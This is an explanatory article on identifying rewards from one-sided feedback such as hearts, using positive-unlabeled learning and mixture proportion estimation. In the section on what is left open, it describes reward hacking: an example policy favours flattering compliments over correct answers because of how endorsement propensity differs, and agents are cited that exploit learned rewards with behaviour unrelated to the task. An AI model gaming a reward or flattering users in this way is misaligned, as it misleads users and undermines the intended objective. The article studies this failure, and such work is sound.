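# When rewards cannot be identified from one-sided feedback, and what that means for optimization

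## What one-sided feedback is, and what it means to identify a reward

One-sided feedback records approval but not disapproval. Likes, bookmarks, purchases and expert demonstrations all take this form. Suppose users of a chat assistant can attach a heart to a message but have no thumbs-down or rating scale. A heart means that the user liked the message. A missing heart is harder to interpret, because the user may have disliked the message, had no opinion, or been satisfied and closed the window without reacting. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen et al., 2025) reports that about one message in a thousand gets a heart on Meta's assistant.

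A missing heart can tell us very little about whether a user liked a message. Suppose, for example, that the assistant sends 1,000 messages, users like 600 of them, and they put a heart on 30 of those 600. Users then liked 570 of the 970 messages without a heart, or 59%, compared with 60% of all messages. If users instead put a heart on 90% of the messages they liked, only 460 messages would have no heart, and users would have liked 60 of these, or 13%. So the meaning of a missing heart depends on how often users put a heart on messages they like. The company running the assistant doesn't know that rate, because it sees only the 1,000 messages and the 30 hearts.

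Machine learning researchers study records like these in positive-unlabeled (PU) learning, where the task is to separate two classes using labeled positives and a pool of unlabeled cases from both classes. The problem predates chat assistants and also occurs outside them. Bekker and Davis (2020), in their survey *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data*, give the example of medical records, which list the diseases that doctors have diagnosed but usually omit the ones a patient does not have. A missing diagnosis may therefore mean that the patient does not have the disease or that the patient never saw a doctor.

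### Notation

Let x be a behaviour, which for the assistant is a reply together with the conversation it answers. The other symbols follow the PU literature.

| Symbol | Name | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| y | approval | 1 if the person judges the behaviour good, 0 otherwise; never observed directly | 1 for 600 messages |
| s | endorsement | 1 if the person sends the positive signal; 0 is silence | 1 for 30 messages |
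| p(x) | probability of approval | Pr(y = 1) for behaviour x | differs by message |
| e(x) | propensity | Pr(s = 1) for behaviour x, given that y = 1 | differs by message |
| q(x) | endorsement rate | Pr(s = 1) for behaviour x | differs by message |
| α | class prior | share of all cases with y = 1 | 0.6 |
| c | label frequency | share of approved cases with s = 1 | 0.05 |

One rule ties the symbols together: people endorse only what they approve of, so s = 1 implies y = 1. A heart on behaviour x then requires two things to happen, first approval and then the decision to express it, which gives

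q(x) = p(x) e(x).

The rule is an idealization, since real users send sarcastic hearts and press the wrong button. Under this rule, the calculation about silent messages becomes a formula. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) uses it. The probability that a person who stayed silent approved of x is p(x)(1 − e(x)) / (1 − p(x)e(x)). When e(x) is close to 0, this is almost p(x).

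Most PU methods need some assumption about propensity. The most common is *selected completely at random* (SCAR), which Elkan and Noto formalized in 2008. Under SCAR, every approved case has the same propensity, so e(x) = c for all x. The messages with hearts are then a fair sample of the messages people liked. The endorsement rate becomes q(x) = c·p(x), so a behaviour with a higher endorsement rate also has a higher probability of approval.

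This is hard to believe for hearts. People may like a joke and a correct answer about tax law equally and still be far more likely to react to the joke. Bekker and colleagues include likes and bookmarks among the cases where such biases arise. They propose a weaker assumption, *selected at random* (SAR), which lets propensity vary with the observed features of the case, such as its topic or tone. The endorsed cases are then a distorted sample of the approved ones, and e(x)/c measures the distortion. If the propensity for jokes is 0.2 and the average over all approved messages is 0.05, jokes are four times as common among the messages with hearts as among the messages people liked.

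Bekker and Davis describe SAR as so general that it essentially always holds, and for the same reason it does not by itself make learning possible. It excludes only a propensity that depends on the probability of approval over and above the observed features. Their names for the assumptions copy those for missing data ("missing completely at random", "missing at random"), but the parallel is loose. A disapproved case never receives a label, so whether y is missing always depends on y. A standard correction for missing data weights each observed case by the inverse of its chance of being observed, but it fails here because that chance is zero for disapproved cases.

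### Two ways the data arise

A chat log is an example of what the PU literature calls the *single-training-set* scenario, in which one sample is drawn from the population and people then endorse part of it. The endorsed fraction of the whole log is αc, here 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03. Anyone who learned α from another source could divide αc by it to get c, and vice versa.

In the *case-control* scenario, the positive cases and the unlabeled cases come from separate samples. For example, a robotics laboratory might have a file of expert demonstrations and a separate, unlabeled log of attempts at the same task, some good and some bad. The number of demonstrations then depends on the laboratory's budget, so the ratio of demonstrations to attempts doesn't indicate how many attempts were good. The laboratory's unlabeled log represents the whole population, with a share α of good cases, whereas the unlabeled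 part of a chat log excludes the cases that received hearts and so has a slightly smaller share of good cases than the population.

Most PU methods work in both scenarios once their derivations are adapted, because in both the learner has a sample of the population and a sample of approved cases filtered by e(x). SCAR is often more plausible in the case-control scenario, where a researcher may have drawn the positives at random. It is still doubtful for demonstrations, because an expert who always folds a shirt sleeves first provides no examples of the other good ways to fold it.

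### Learning a reward and training a policy on it

A reward is a number attached to behaviour, and a system trained by reinforcement learning adjusts what it does to collect more reward. For many tasks nobody can write down a suitable formula for the reward, so reward learning uses an algorithm to fit a reward function to data about what people want, such as demonstrations or choices between alternatives. With hearts, the simplest method codes every message with a heart as 1 and every other message as 0, trains a model to predict the code, and uses the predicted probability as the score. With enough data and a flexible enough model, that score approaches q(x) for the messages the log covers. It estimates how likely people are to endorse a reply, but the people who built the assistant presumably cared about p(x).

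The second stage is policy optimization. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible action in each situation. For an assistant, the situation is the conversation so far and the action is the next reply. An optimal policy has the highest expected reward, summed over steps if the task has several. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the usual loop for language models, in which the model writes several replies to a prompt, the learned reward scores them, and an update makes the better-scoring replies more likely. The book calls the learned reward "at best a proxy objective" and warns that the process is prone to over-optimization. Training therefore usually limits how much the policy can change.

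### Identification and shortage of data

The trouble with hearts is only partly that they are rare. Take one particular reply with an endorsement rate of 0.1. Two quite different situations produce it:

- Users approve of the reply 20% of the time and endorse half of what they approve of: 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1.
- Users approve of the reply 50% of the time and endorse a fifth of what they approve of: 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

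A company that has shown this reply 100 times and counted 10 hearts has too little data to estimate q(x) precisely. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 5% to 18%. After a million showings, the interval is only about a tenth of a percentage point wide. But the company still cannot tell the two situations apart, and more data won't help, because both predict the same rate of hearts.

Econometricians have separated these two difficulties since 1949, when Tjalling Koopmans did so formally. As Manski (2026) recounts in *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, Koopmans supposed that the researcher already knows the exact probability distribution of the observations, and asked what remains unknown. A quantity is *identifiable* if that distribution, together with the assumptions of the model, determines it uniquely. In the example, q(x) is identifiable and p(x) is not.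 Lewbel (2018), who surveys more than two dozen uses of the word in *The Identification Zoo*, stresses that identification comes before any choice of statistical method, because a quantity that is not identified has no consistent estimator, meaning one that converges to the true value as data accumulate.

Data can narrow down a quantity without identifying it. The *identified set* contains all the values that fit the distribution of the data equally well. For the reply above, propensity cannot exceed 1, so the identified set for the probability of approval, p(x), runs from 0.1 to 1. Outside knowledge can shrink this set. If a survey established that users endorse between a quarter and a half of the replies of this kind that they like, p(x) would have to lie between 0.2 and 0.4. Assuming a propensity of exactly 0.25 would reduce the set to the single value 0.4, but that answer would be only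 as good as the assumption. Stronger assumptions give sharper conclusions that deserve less belief, a trade-off Manski calls the law of decreasing credibility. Collecting more data of the same kind does not shrink the identified set, although better data can.

The same definitions apply to a whole reward function. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) start from the observation that several reward functions often fit the data equally well, even with infinite data. They show this for demonstrations and comparisons, so the problem is not unique to one-sided feedback. Which rewards remain in the set depends on the kind of feedback.

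### Other kinds of feedback

One-sided feedback is closely related to label noise. Silence can be treated as a "no" that is sometimes wrong. Under SCAR this description is exact, because an approved case gets the wrong label with probability 1 − c and a disapproved case never does. Ordinary noisy labels have errors in both directions, so a "yes" may also be wrong. One-sided feedback is cleaner in that respect, since every heart counts as proof of approval. But the errors in the "no" labels become unmanageable when hearts are rare, because nearly all approved cases are then mislabeled.

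Pairwise comparisons, the usual feedback data for training language models, differ from one-sided feedback. An annotator sees two replies and picks the better one, so every judgment has a loser, and training can push the policy away from it. Comparisons don't measure absolute quality, since the winner may be the better of two bad replies. But the annotator has looked at both, so the losing reply was judged worse rather than simply left without a reaction.

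Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can be nearly as sparse as hearts, and they also suffer from selection bias. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, point out that the people who click are mostly delighted or angry, and that a plain average of their ratings can miss a system's true quality by 40 to 50 percentage points. Such ratings still include cases known to be bad, whereas hearts alone give a learner no confirmed example of what to avoid.

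The phrase "one-sided feedback" also has another established meaning, in which the learner sees an outcome only after making a positive decision. A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it grants the loan, and an employer learns how a candidate performs only after hiring them. *Individually Fair Learning with One-Sided Feedback*, by Bechavod and Roth (2022), uses the phrase in this sense. Theorists call the problem "apple tasting", after work by Helmbold and colleagues in 2000, because the learner has to eat an apple to find out whether it is good. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting*, by Devale, Phillips and Ramaswami (2026), keeps the rule that the learner sees the true label only when it predicts 1, and lets the learner choose which apple to try next. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) uses bail as an example with the same structure, since judges observe reoffending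 only among the defendants they release.

The resemblance to hearts is superficial, because a bank that grants a loan observes default as well as repayment. It can get a missing label by accepting one more applicant, at the risk of making a mistake. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) proves that when some rule available to the learner is always right, the expected number of mistakes over T rounds stays bounded, grows like √T, or grows like T. With full feedback, growth like √T does not occur. The owner of the chat assistant cannot get missing labels this way, because showing a reply to another thousand people may bring more hearts but will never bring a recorded dislike.

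The two problems overlap in one respect, because an assistant also gets no hearts for replies it never gives. If behaviour is *untried*, even q(x) is unknown. *Unendorsed* behaviour is present in the data but has an endorsement rate of zero, either because nobody approves of it or because nobody who approves ever says so. *Endorsed* behaviour has a rate above zero, which proves that some people approve but not how many.

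### What is left open, and whether it matters

This raises two questions. The first is how much about approval remains undetermined when the only data are endorsements, even an unlimited number of them. The second is whether a policy trained on a reward learned from endorsements will exploit what they leave undetermined. Doing so would be *reward hacking*, which means raising the learned reward in ways that do not serve what the reward was meant to measure.

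Data that cannot identify a reward may still be enough to optimize it. Skalse and colleagues show that ambiguity is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same result in its intended use. SCAR provides a simple example. If c is unknown, nobody can recover p(x) from q(x) = c·p(x), but every candidate value of c ranks the replies in the same order, so a policy that picks the highest-scoring reply still picks the right one.

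When the propensity to endorse varies between responses, endorsement rates can rank them differently than approval does. Suppose users approve of a plain, correct answer 90% of the time and endorse 1% of the answers they approve of, while they approve of a compliment 50% of the time and endorse 4% of those. The endorsement rates are 0.009 for the answer and 0.02 for the compliment, so a policy that maximizes the learned reward gives the compliment. Estimation error isn't the cause, because the learned reward predicts endorsements perfectly.

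Errors in the fitted reward also cause problems. *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning* (Xu and Denil, 2021), which brought PU methods to robot training, describes agents that find high-scoring behaviour unrelated to the intended task. The opposite failure can occur in imitation learning, where the learned reward comes to tell the agent from the expert by trivial differences and gives the agent a low score whatever it does.

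## Why the share of good cases cannot be read off endorsements

Under SCAR, the most favourable assumption for a learner, the replies with hearts are a fair sample of the replies users like. A company with unlimited data would know two distributions exactly: F, which describes all the replies in its log, and H, which describes the replies users approve of. It would not know G, the distribution of the replies users disapprove of, because nobody marks those. The three are related by

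F = (1 − α)G + αH,

where α is the class prior, the share of all replies that users approve of.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott (2010), in *Semi-Supervised Novelty Detection*, showed that F and H do not determine α. Suppose the equation holds for some α. Now move some replies, making up a share δ of the whole log, from the approved group to the disapproved group, and choose them so that they have the same mix as H. The approved group shrinks to α − δ, but its distribution is still H. The disapproved group grows to 1 − α + δ, and its distribution becomes

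G′ = [(1 − α)G + δH] / (1 − α + δ).

The two groups still add up to F. Nobody observed G, so no observation rules out G′, and every smaller value of α fits the data as well as the true one.

But α cannot be raised without limit. Solving the equation for G gives (F − αH)/(1 − α), which cannot be negative for any kind of reply x. So α cannot exceed f(x)/h(x), where f(x) and h(x) are the frequencies of x under F and H. The smallest of these ratios is the maximum mixture proportion, α_max. Unlimited data would determine α_max, but not how far below it the true share lies.

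### Warm and plain replies

Suppose half of the assistant's replies are warm and half are plain. Of the replies with hearts, 80% are warm and 20% are plain. The ratio f(x)/h(x) is 0.5/0.8 = 0.625 for warm replies and 0.5/0.2 = 2.5 for plain ones, so α_max is 0.625. By Bayes' rule, the probability of approval is p(x) = αh(x)/f(x). Two possible values of α give the following results.

| | Warm | Plain |
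|---|---|---|
| All replies, F | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Approved replies, H | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Disapproved replies, G, if α = 0.625 | 0 | 1 |
| Probability of approval, p(x), if α = 0.625 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Disapproved replies, G, if α = 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Probability of approval, p(x), if α = 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.1 |

The company would see the same data whether α is 0.625 or 0.25. In the first case, users like every warm reply and a quarter of the plain ones. In the second, they dislike most replies of both kinds.

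A chat log also gives the overall rate of hearts. If 3% of all replies have a heart, users must like at least 3% of them, so α could still be anywhere from 0.03 to 0.625.

Users approve of warm replies four times as often as plain ones at either value of α, because α cancels when one p(x) is divided by the other. Elkan and Noto (2008) gave the general result in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*. Under SCAR, p(x) = q(x)/c, so a classifier trained to predict hearts can rank replies by approval even when c is unknown.

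The ranking can also stay the same when some hearts are mistaken. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) considers two labeled classes that each contain an unknown share of cases from the other. The order stays the same if the two shares add up to less than one and the mislabeled cases are a random sample of their true class. Differences in propensity can still reverse the order, as in the earlier example of the correct answer and the compliment.

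A company can use a ranking to choose between a warm reply and a plain one, but not to decide whether either is acceptable. If the company wants to keep only replies that users are more likely than not to approve of, the right choice depends on α. It should keep the warm replies when α is 0.625 and neither kind when α is 0.25. Bekker and Davis note that many PU methods require the class prior as an input, so anyone using these methods has to get its value from another source.

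### Assumptions that restore a single answer

Determining a single value of α from F and H requires an assumption about G. The strongest assumption in common use is that the classes are separable, meaning that users either always approve or always disapprove of a given kind of case. Then p(x) is always 0 or 1, and f(x)/h(x) equals α for every kind of case that users approve of. The warm and plain replies violate this assumption, which we can detect from the data in this example because their ratios differ.

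Elkan and Noto relied on separability without listing it among their assumptions. To estimate c, they averaged the predicted endorsement rate over the endorsed cases, and their proof sets p(x) to 1 for each of those cases. But p(x) describes everyone who gets a reply with the same features, and a heart shows only that one user approved once. In expectation, the average equals c multiplied by the mean of p(x) among endorsed cases, so it is accurate only if that mean is close to 1. In their demonstration on points from two Gaussian distributions, the method gave an estimate of 0.1928 for a true c of 0.2.

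Elkan and Noto's estimate of c, the average predicted rate over the endorsed cases, fails for the assistant. With hearts on 3% of replies, the endorsement rates are 4.8% for warm replies and 1.2% for plain ones, and their average over the endorsed replies is 4.08%. Using this as c gives α = 0.03/0.0408 = 0.74, which is above the largest possible value, α_max, and gives warm replies a 118% probability of approval. Elkan and Noto also considered using the highest predicted rate, here 4.8%, which gives α_max. They preferred the average because a maximum depends on a single case and is much noisier.

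A weaker assumption is that there is an *anchor set*, a group of cases that includes some approved ones and no disapproved ones. On that group f(x)/h(x) equals α, and the classes may overlap everywhere else. Sanderson and Scott (2013), in *Class Proportion Estimation with Application to Multiclass Anomaly Rejection*, argue that this is often reasonable and give handwritten digits as an example. A sloppy 7 may look like a 1, but some 7s are unmistakable. The assumption fails if a single measurement follows a bell curve in each class, with the same spread but different averages, because every value then occurs in both classes.

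The bell curves do satisfy *irreducibility*, an assumption Blanchard, Lee and Scott introduced under the name "proper novelty". It requires that G is not a mixture containing H, or equivalently that g(x)/h(x) gets arbitrarily close to zero somewhere, where g(x) is the frequency of x under G. Far enough out in the tail on the positive side, positives outnumber negatives by any given factor, although some negatives always remain. If irreducibility holds, α equals α_max.

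Irreducibility fails when every kind of case has at least some fixed, nonzero chance of being negative. Zhu, Fjeldsted and colleagues (2023), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation Beyond Irreducibility*, proved that the maximum of p(x) is α/α_max. So if even the best-liked kind of reply displeases one user in five, p(x) never exceeds 0.8, and α_max is 25% higher than the true share. In the table, the disapproved replies at α = 0.25 are 40% warm and 60% plain, which is the same as an equal mixture of H and a distribution containing only plain replies. An estimator that looks for the largest possible α counts the H half of this mixture as approved.

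Zhu and colleagues describe several applications where this happens:

- In gamma spectroscopy, background radiation covers all the energies that the source of interest emits, so no energy reading is certain to come from the source.
- In marketing, no set of customer characteristics makes a purchase certain.
- In public health, people underreport smoking and intimate partner violence, so even the groups most likely to report them don't report every time.

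Assistant replies resemble the marketing case. Users' tastes differ, and it's hard to think of a kind of reply that every user would like. An estimator that returns α_max will still estimate a 100% approval rate for the most endorsed kind.

The data cannot reveal this error. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Mixture Proportion Estimation without Irreducibility*, point out that checking irreducibility would take a sample from G, which is missing. Jain, White and Radivojac (2016), in *Estimating the class prior and posterior from noisy positives and unlabeled data*, prove that an irreducible description exists for any two observed distributions that differ. They recommend it because it makes the two classes as different as possible and fits the data no worse than any other. Those are reasonable grounds for a convention, but they are not evidence that users like every warm reply.

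The weakest condition of the four comes from Zhu and colleagues, who replace the assumption about G with a piece of outside knowledge. Someone has to know, for at least one group of cases A, the highest probability of approval in that group, s. Then

α = s × (smallest value of f(x)/h(x) in A).

Suppose a survey finds that users approve of 40% of warm replies. Then α = 0.4 × 0.625 = 0.25. A survey finding that users approve of 10% of plain replies would give the same α, since 0.1 × 2.5 = 0.25. Irreducibility is the special case in which A contains every kind of approved case and s is 1.

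To apply the condition to complicated data, Zhu and colleagues randomly discard part of the unlabeled sample. In the example, they would keep 40% of the warm replies and all the plain ones, which leaves 70% of the sample. An ordinary estimator would return 0.357 on this reduced sample, and multiplying by 0.7 gives 0.25. An upper limit on approval also helps. If the survey showed only that users approve of at most 60% of warm replies, the same procedure would give 0.375, which is too high but closer to the true share than 0.625. A company that has only hearts cannot use the condition, because s cannot be found from the log.

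Statisticians can also assume a mathematical form for the distributions. Liu, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Positive and Unlabeled Data*, assume that the logarithm of g(x)/h(x) is a linear function of the features. This can identify α if the features take many values, because a straight line then fits few of the possible curves. If the only feature distinguishes warm from plain, it takes just two values, and α remains undetermined because a straight line fits any two points.

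### Identifiable shares can still be hard to estimate

Even if irreducibility is true, a real sample may say little about α. The two bell curves show why. Let the positives have an average of 0.5 and the negatives an average of 0, both with a standard deviation of 1, and let the true α be 0.5. The ratio f(x)/h(x) approaches 0.5 only far out in the tail:

- Among cases above 2, which include 6.7% of the positives, the ratio of the two shares is 0.67.
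- Above 3, with 0.6% of the positives, it is 0.61.
- Above 4, it is 0.57, but only about one positive in 4,300 is that high.

A laboratory with 10,000 positive examples would have about two cases from which to estimate this last ratio.

Blanchard, Lee and Scott constructed an estimator that converges to α_max whatever the distributions are, but no rate of convergence can be guaranteed if irreducibility is the only assumption. Garg, Wu and colleagues (2021) note in *Mixture Proportion Estimation and PU Learning* that any estimator may then converge arbitrarily slowly. This is because, for any proposed rate, there is some G that becomes rare relative to H only in a region too small for samples of the relevant size to reach.

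Blanchard, Lee and Scott also proved that finite samples can give an upper confidence limit on α that is valid for all distributions, but no useful lower limit, even under irreducibility. (The theorem requires H to contain events of arbitrarily small probability, as any continuous distribution does.) A laboratory with separate samples of demonstrations and attempts could thus show that at most 60% of the attempts were good, but without further assumptions it could not show that at least 10% were.

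Scott (2015), in *A Rate of Convergence for Mixture Proportion Estimation*, obtained the first guaranteed rate by assuming an anchor set, a region that contains a fixed fraction of the positives and no negatives. The estimator then no longer has to search ever further into a tail, and its error shrinks in proportion to √(log n / n), where n is the size of the smaller sample. The early estimator of Blanchard, Lee and Scott was also too slow to compute. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016) published the first efficient algorithm with a proven rate, but Garg and colleagues found that it performs poorly on data with many features and becomes slow on large datasets.

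### Best-bin estimation

With many features, nobody can tabulate f(x)/h(x) for each kind of case. Jain and colleagues showed that each case can be reduced to one number, the score from a classifier trained to separate labeled from unlabeled cases. If the classifier ranks the cases correctly, the scores have the same maximum mixture proportion as the original data.

Garg and colleagues use such scores in *best-bin estimation*:

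1. Train a classifier to separate positive from unlabeled cases, and hold back part of both samples.
2. Score the held-back cases.
3. For each threshold t, compute F(t), the share of unlabeled cases that score at least t, and H(t), the same share for positives.
4. Find the threshold at which F(t)/H(t) plus a margin for sampling error is smallest. The margin is proportional to 1/H(t), so it grows as fewer positives remain above the threshold.
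5. Return F(t)/H(t) at that threshold as the estimate of α.

The method works because F(t)/H(t) equals α + (1 − α)G(t)/H(t), where G(t) is the share of negatives above the threshold. At the lowest threshold every case passes and the ratio is 1. Raising the threshold removes negatives faster than positives, so the ratio falls towards α, but fewer cases are left for the estimate. If some threshold has no negatives and a fixed share of positives above it, the cases above it are again an anchor set, now defined by scores, and the error shrinks like 1/√n. If some negatives remain, the estimate is too high by (1 − α)G(t)/H(t), however large the samples are.

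Applied to the warm and plain replies, the method would set the threshold so that only warm replies pass. It would then return 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, whether the true share was 0.625 or 0.25. The bell curves satisfy irreducibility and have a true share of 0.5, but the method overestimates it even with large samples. With 10,000 cases in each sample and a 90% confidence level, the formula selects a threshold that 31% of the positives pass and gives an estimate of about 0.76. With a million cases in each sample, the estimate is still about 0.67.

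Long training also makes the top group less pure, because the classifier treats every unlabeled case as negative and learns to give low scores to the positives hidden among them. Garg and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating α and training the classifier. After each estimate, they set aside that share of the unlabeled cases, choosing those the classifier scores as most likely to be positive, and train on the rest.

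### Regrouping

Yao and colleagues try to reduce the error that arises when irreducibility fails. If G contains a share β of H, the usual estimators converge to α + (1 − α)β. For the replies with α = 0.25, β is 0.5, so the estimators converge to 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.625.

They change the problem into one where irreducibility holds. They choose a set of cases A in which negatives are rare relative to positives and reassign the negatives in A to the positive class. The remaining negatives never occur in A, so A is an anchor set for the new problem. The new positive share is α + (1 − α)G(A), where G(A) is the fraction of the original negatives that fall in A. This still exceeds α, but by less than before if G(A) is smaller than β.

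Nobody can pick out the negatives in A, so the practical version is an approximation:

1. Train a classifier to separate the unlabeled sample from the positive sample.
2. Score the unlabeled cases and find the ones that look most like positives.
3. Copy these cases into the positive sample. Yao and colleagues copy a number equal to 10% of the unlabeled sample.
4. Run any existing estimator on the unlabeled sample and the enlarged positive sample.

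For the warm and plain replies, with equal sample sizes, the copied cases would all be warm. The share of warm replies among the positives would rise from 80% to 82%, and the estimate would fall from 0.625 to 0.611. That would bring the estimate slightly closer to the true share if it is 0.25, but would introduce a slight error if it is 0.625. The procedure must give the same answer in both cases because the data are the same.

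It can still help if the usual estimates tend to be too high in practice. Yao and colleagues tested it on nine real datasets with known labels, using samples of 800 to 3,200 cases. The errors below are average absolute differences from the true share.

| Estimator | Error | Error with regrouping |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaMax | 0.116 | 0.100 |
| KM2, from Ramaswamy and colleagues | 0.117 | 0.111 |
| KM1, from the same work | 0.146 | 0.121 |
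| ROC method, from Scott | 0.157 | 0.136 |
| Elkan and Noto | 0.311 | 0.297 |

Regrouping reduced the average error of all five methods, though not on every dataset. On the "bank" dataset, it made AlphaMax worse at all three sample sizes. The best combination was still off by ten percentage points on average, and the method that assumes separable classes was off by about thirty.

### Choosing a model without known negatives

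Researchers usually tune a classifier by checking its accuracy on labeled cases from both classes, but a PU learner has no labeled negatives. In *Accessible, Realistic, and Fair Evaluation of Positive-Unlabeled Learning Algorithms*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that many published comparisons had used labeled negatives for tuning anyway. They retested 17 algorithms and compared this practice with two criteria that need only positive and unlabeled cases.

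*Proxy accuracy* is 2α times the share of positives that the classifier accepts, plus the share of unlabeled cases that it rejects. If α is correct, its expected value is the true accuracy plus α, so it ranks classifiers correctly. A wrong α can change the ranking. For example, suppose one classifier accepts warm replies and rejects plain ones, while another rejects everything. The first scores 1.6α + 0.5 and the second scores 1, so the first scores higher only if α is above 0.3125. Someone who used α_max = 0.625 when the true share was 0.25 would choose the first classifier, even though the second is more accurate.

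*Proxy AUC* is the probability that a randomly chosen positive scores higher than a randomly chosen unlabeled case, with ties counted as half. Computing it does not require α. Some of the unlabeled cases are positives, which lowers the figure but does not change which classifier has the higher expected value. Proxy AUC measures how well a classifier ranks cases and does not show where to put the threshold.

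The results on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, show how much the criterion can matter. The table gives the test accuracy, in percent, of four of the algorithms on a version of the task where guessing would score 50.

| Algorithm | Tuned by proxy accuracy | Tuned by proxy AUC | Tuned with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVIR, from Garg and colleagues | 85.5 | 83.3 | 86.5 |
| VPU | 84.9 | 65.7 | 85.8 |
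| P3MIX-E | 72.7 | 50.0 | 74.0 |
| Holistic-PU | 50.2 | 50.0 | 81.8 |

Holistic-PU performed respectably when the researchers tuned it with true labels, but no better than guessing when they tuned it without them. No algorithm was best on every dataset and measure, and some of the early, simple ones did well.

Part of the difference between algorithms came from how the researchers built the test data. Many methods are designed for an unlabeled sample that represents the whole population, but in a single log the unlabeled sample lacks the labeled positives. Wang and colleagues corrected this by adding them back during training. The accuracy of one early method, uPU, rose from 80.2% to 85.9% on the same task.

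P3MIX-E shows most clearly that a method can rank cases well but classify them poorly. With settings chosen by proxy AUC, it ranked a random positive above a random negative about 93% of the time, more often than with settings chosen using the true labels. But its accuracy was 50%, because its threshold was in the wrong place.

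## Telling approval apart from willingness to endorse

If users are equally likely to heart any reply they approve of (the SCAR assumption), ranking replies by how often they receive hearts also ranks them correctly by approval, even if the class prior is unknown. If that likelihood varies between replies, the ranking can be wrong, because the log only shows the endorsement rate q(x) = p(x)e(x), and both the probability of approval p(x) and the propensity to endorse e(x) are unknown.

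### The likelihood contains only the product

Many statistical methods choose the model with the highest likelihood, which is the probability a model assigns to the observed data. A message with a heart contributes p(x)e(x) to the likelihood, and a silent message contributes 1 − p(x)e(x). The logarithm of the likelihood is the sum, over all messages, of

s ln[p(x)e(x)] + (1 − s) ln[1 − p(x)e(x)].

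In *When are time-to-event models a waste of time?*, Weng and Engelhard (2026) derive this formula for medical studies that end before some patients receive their diagnosis, a problem called right-censoring. They point out that the likelihood stays the same if we multiply one factor by a constant and divide the other by it, or if we swap the two factors. Suppose users like 80% of the assistant's farewells and put a heart on 5% of the ones they like. The log would look the same if they liked 5% of the farewells and put a heart on 80% of those. Furmańczyk, Mielniczuk and colleagues (2022) had already described this swap in *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* and called identification "clearly impossible in general".

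Many other changes also leave the likelihood the same. For any function p′(x) between q(x) and 1, e′(x) = q(x)/p′(x) is a valid probability, and the product p′(x)e′(x) is still q(x). So the identified set for p(x) runs from q(x) to 1, and choosing a value for one kind of reply doesn't restrict the others.

The lower end of this range can be informative. If 60% of the people who get a reply put a heart on it, most of them approve of it. But the upper end is 1 for every behaviour, so without further assumptions endorsements can never show that a behaviour is bad. They also cannot show that it is worse than another behaviour, unless everyone endorses the other one. Without SCAR, we also lose the 62.5% upper limit on the share of approved replies in the example of warm and plain replies.

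### Farewells, answers and refusals

Suppose users put hearts on 4% of the assistant's farewells, 2% of its factual answers and none of its refusals. Two accounts of the same log are:

| | Farewells | Factual answers | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Endorsement rate | 4% | 2% | 0% |
| First account: propensity | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| First account: approval | 80% | 40% | 0% |
| Second account: propensity | 8% | 2.5% | 0% |
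| Second account: approval | 50% | 80% | anything from 0% to 100% |

The second account is plausible. People may tap a heart to say goodbye, while someone who wanted a fact may leave without tapping anything. Hardly anyone thanks an assistant for refusing, even if they agree on reflection that it was right to. A company that rewards hearts will favour farewells over answers under both accounts, but users prefer farewells only under the first.

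Some methods assume that every approved behaviour has a propensity above zero. Under that assumption, a true endorsement rate of zero would prove that nobody approves of refusals, but we can't establish from a real log that the rate is exactly zero. If 10,000 refusals have received no hearts, the 95% upper limit on the rate is about 0.03%, so users could still approve of every refusal and put a heart on only three in 10,000.

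### Known propensities

If the propensities are known, we can calculate p(x) = q(x)/e(x) wherever e(x) is above zero. Bekker and colleagues use this to train a model by counting each endorsed case as 1/e(x) approved cases and subtracting the extra 1/e(x) − 1 cases from the disapproved ones. They prove that the resulting loss equals, on average, the loss computed from the true labels.

For example, suppose the log contains 1,000 factual answers, 20 of which have hearts, and the propensity is 2.5%. Each heart represents 40 approved answers, for a total of 800. The method first counts the 980 answers without hearts as disapproved, then subtracts 39 for each heart, leaving 200. The estimated approval rate is 80%.

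This estimate is imprecise when hearts are rare. The number of hearts on 1,000 such answers has a standard deviation of about 4.4, and each heart counts as 40 approved answers, so the estimated approval rate has a standard deviation of about 18 percentage points. More data would make the estimate more precise but would not correct a wrong propensity. Someone who used 5% instead of 2.5% would still estimate 40% approval.

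Assuming that propensities are known is credible when the people who collect the data also decide which approved cases to label. For example, a robotics laboratory might have an expert judge every attempt and then publish a random tenth of the good ones. With hearts, users decide which approved cases to label, and the company could learn their propensities only by collecting more feedback, such as by asking a random sample of users what they thought.

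### Propensity that depends on fewer features

When the propensities are unknown, Bekker and colleagues require them to depend on fewer features than approval does. For example, if propensity depends only on whether a message is a farewell or an answer, while approval also depends on the message's length, then SCAR holds within each type of message.

Suppose half the messages of each type are short. Users put hearts on 2.5% of short answers and 1.5% of long ones, so they approve of short answers 5/3 times as often as long ones. For farewells the rates are 5% and 3%, the same ratio. We still can't compare farewells with answers, because each type has its own unknown propensity. As Bekker and colleagues note, each group needs one of the additional assumptions that determine the class prior under SCAR.

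One such assumption is that users approve of every short message of either type. The propensity is then 5% for farewells and 2.5% for answers, and average approval is 80% for both. But the log would be identical if no kind of farewell pleased everyone, the true propensity for farewells were 8%, and users approved of only 50% of farewells.

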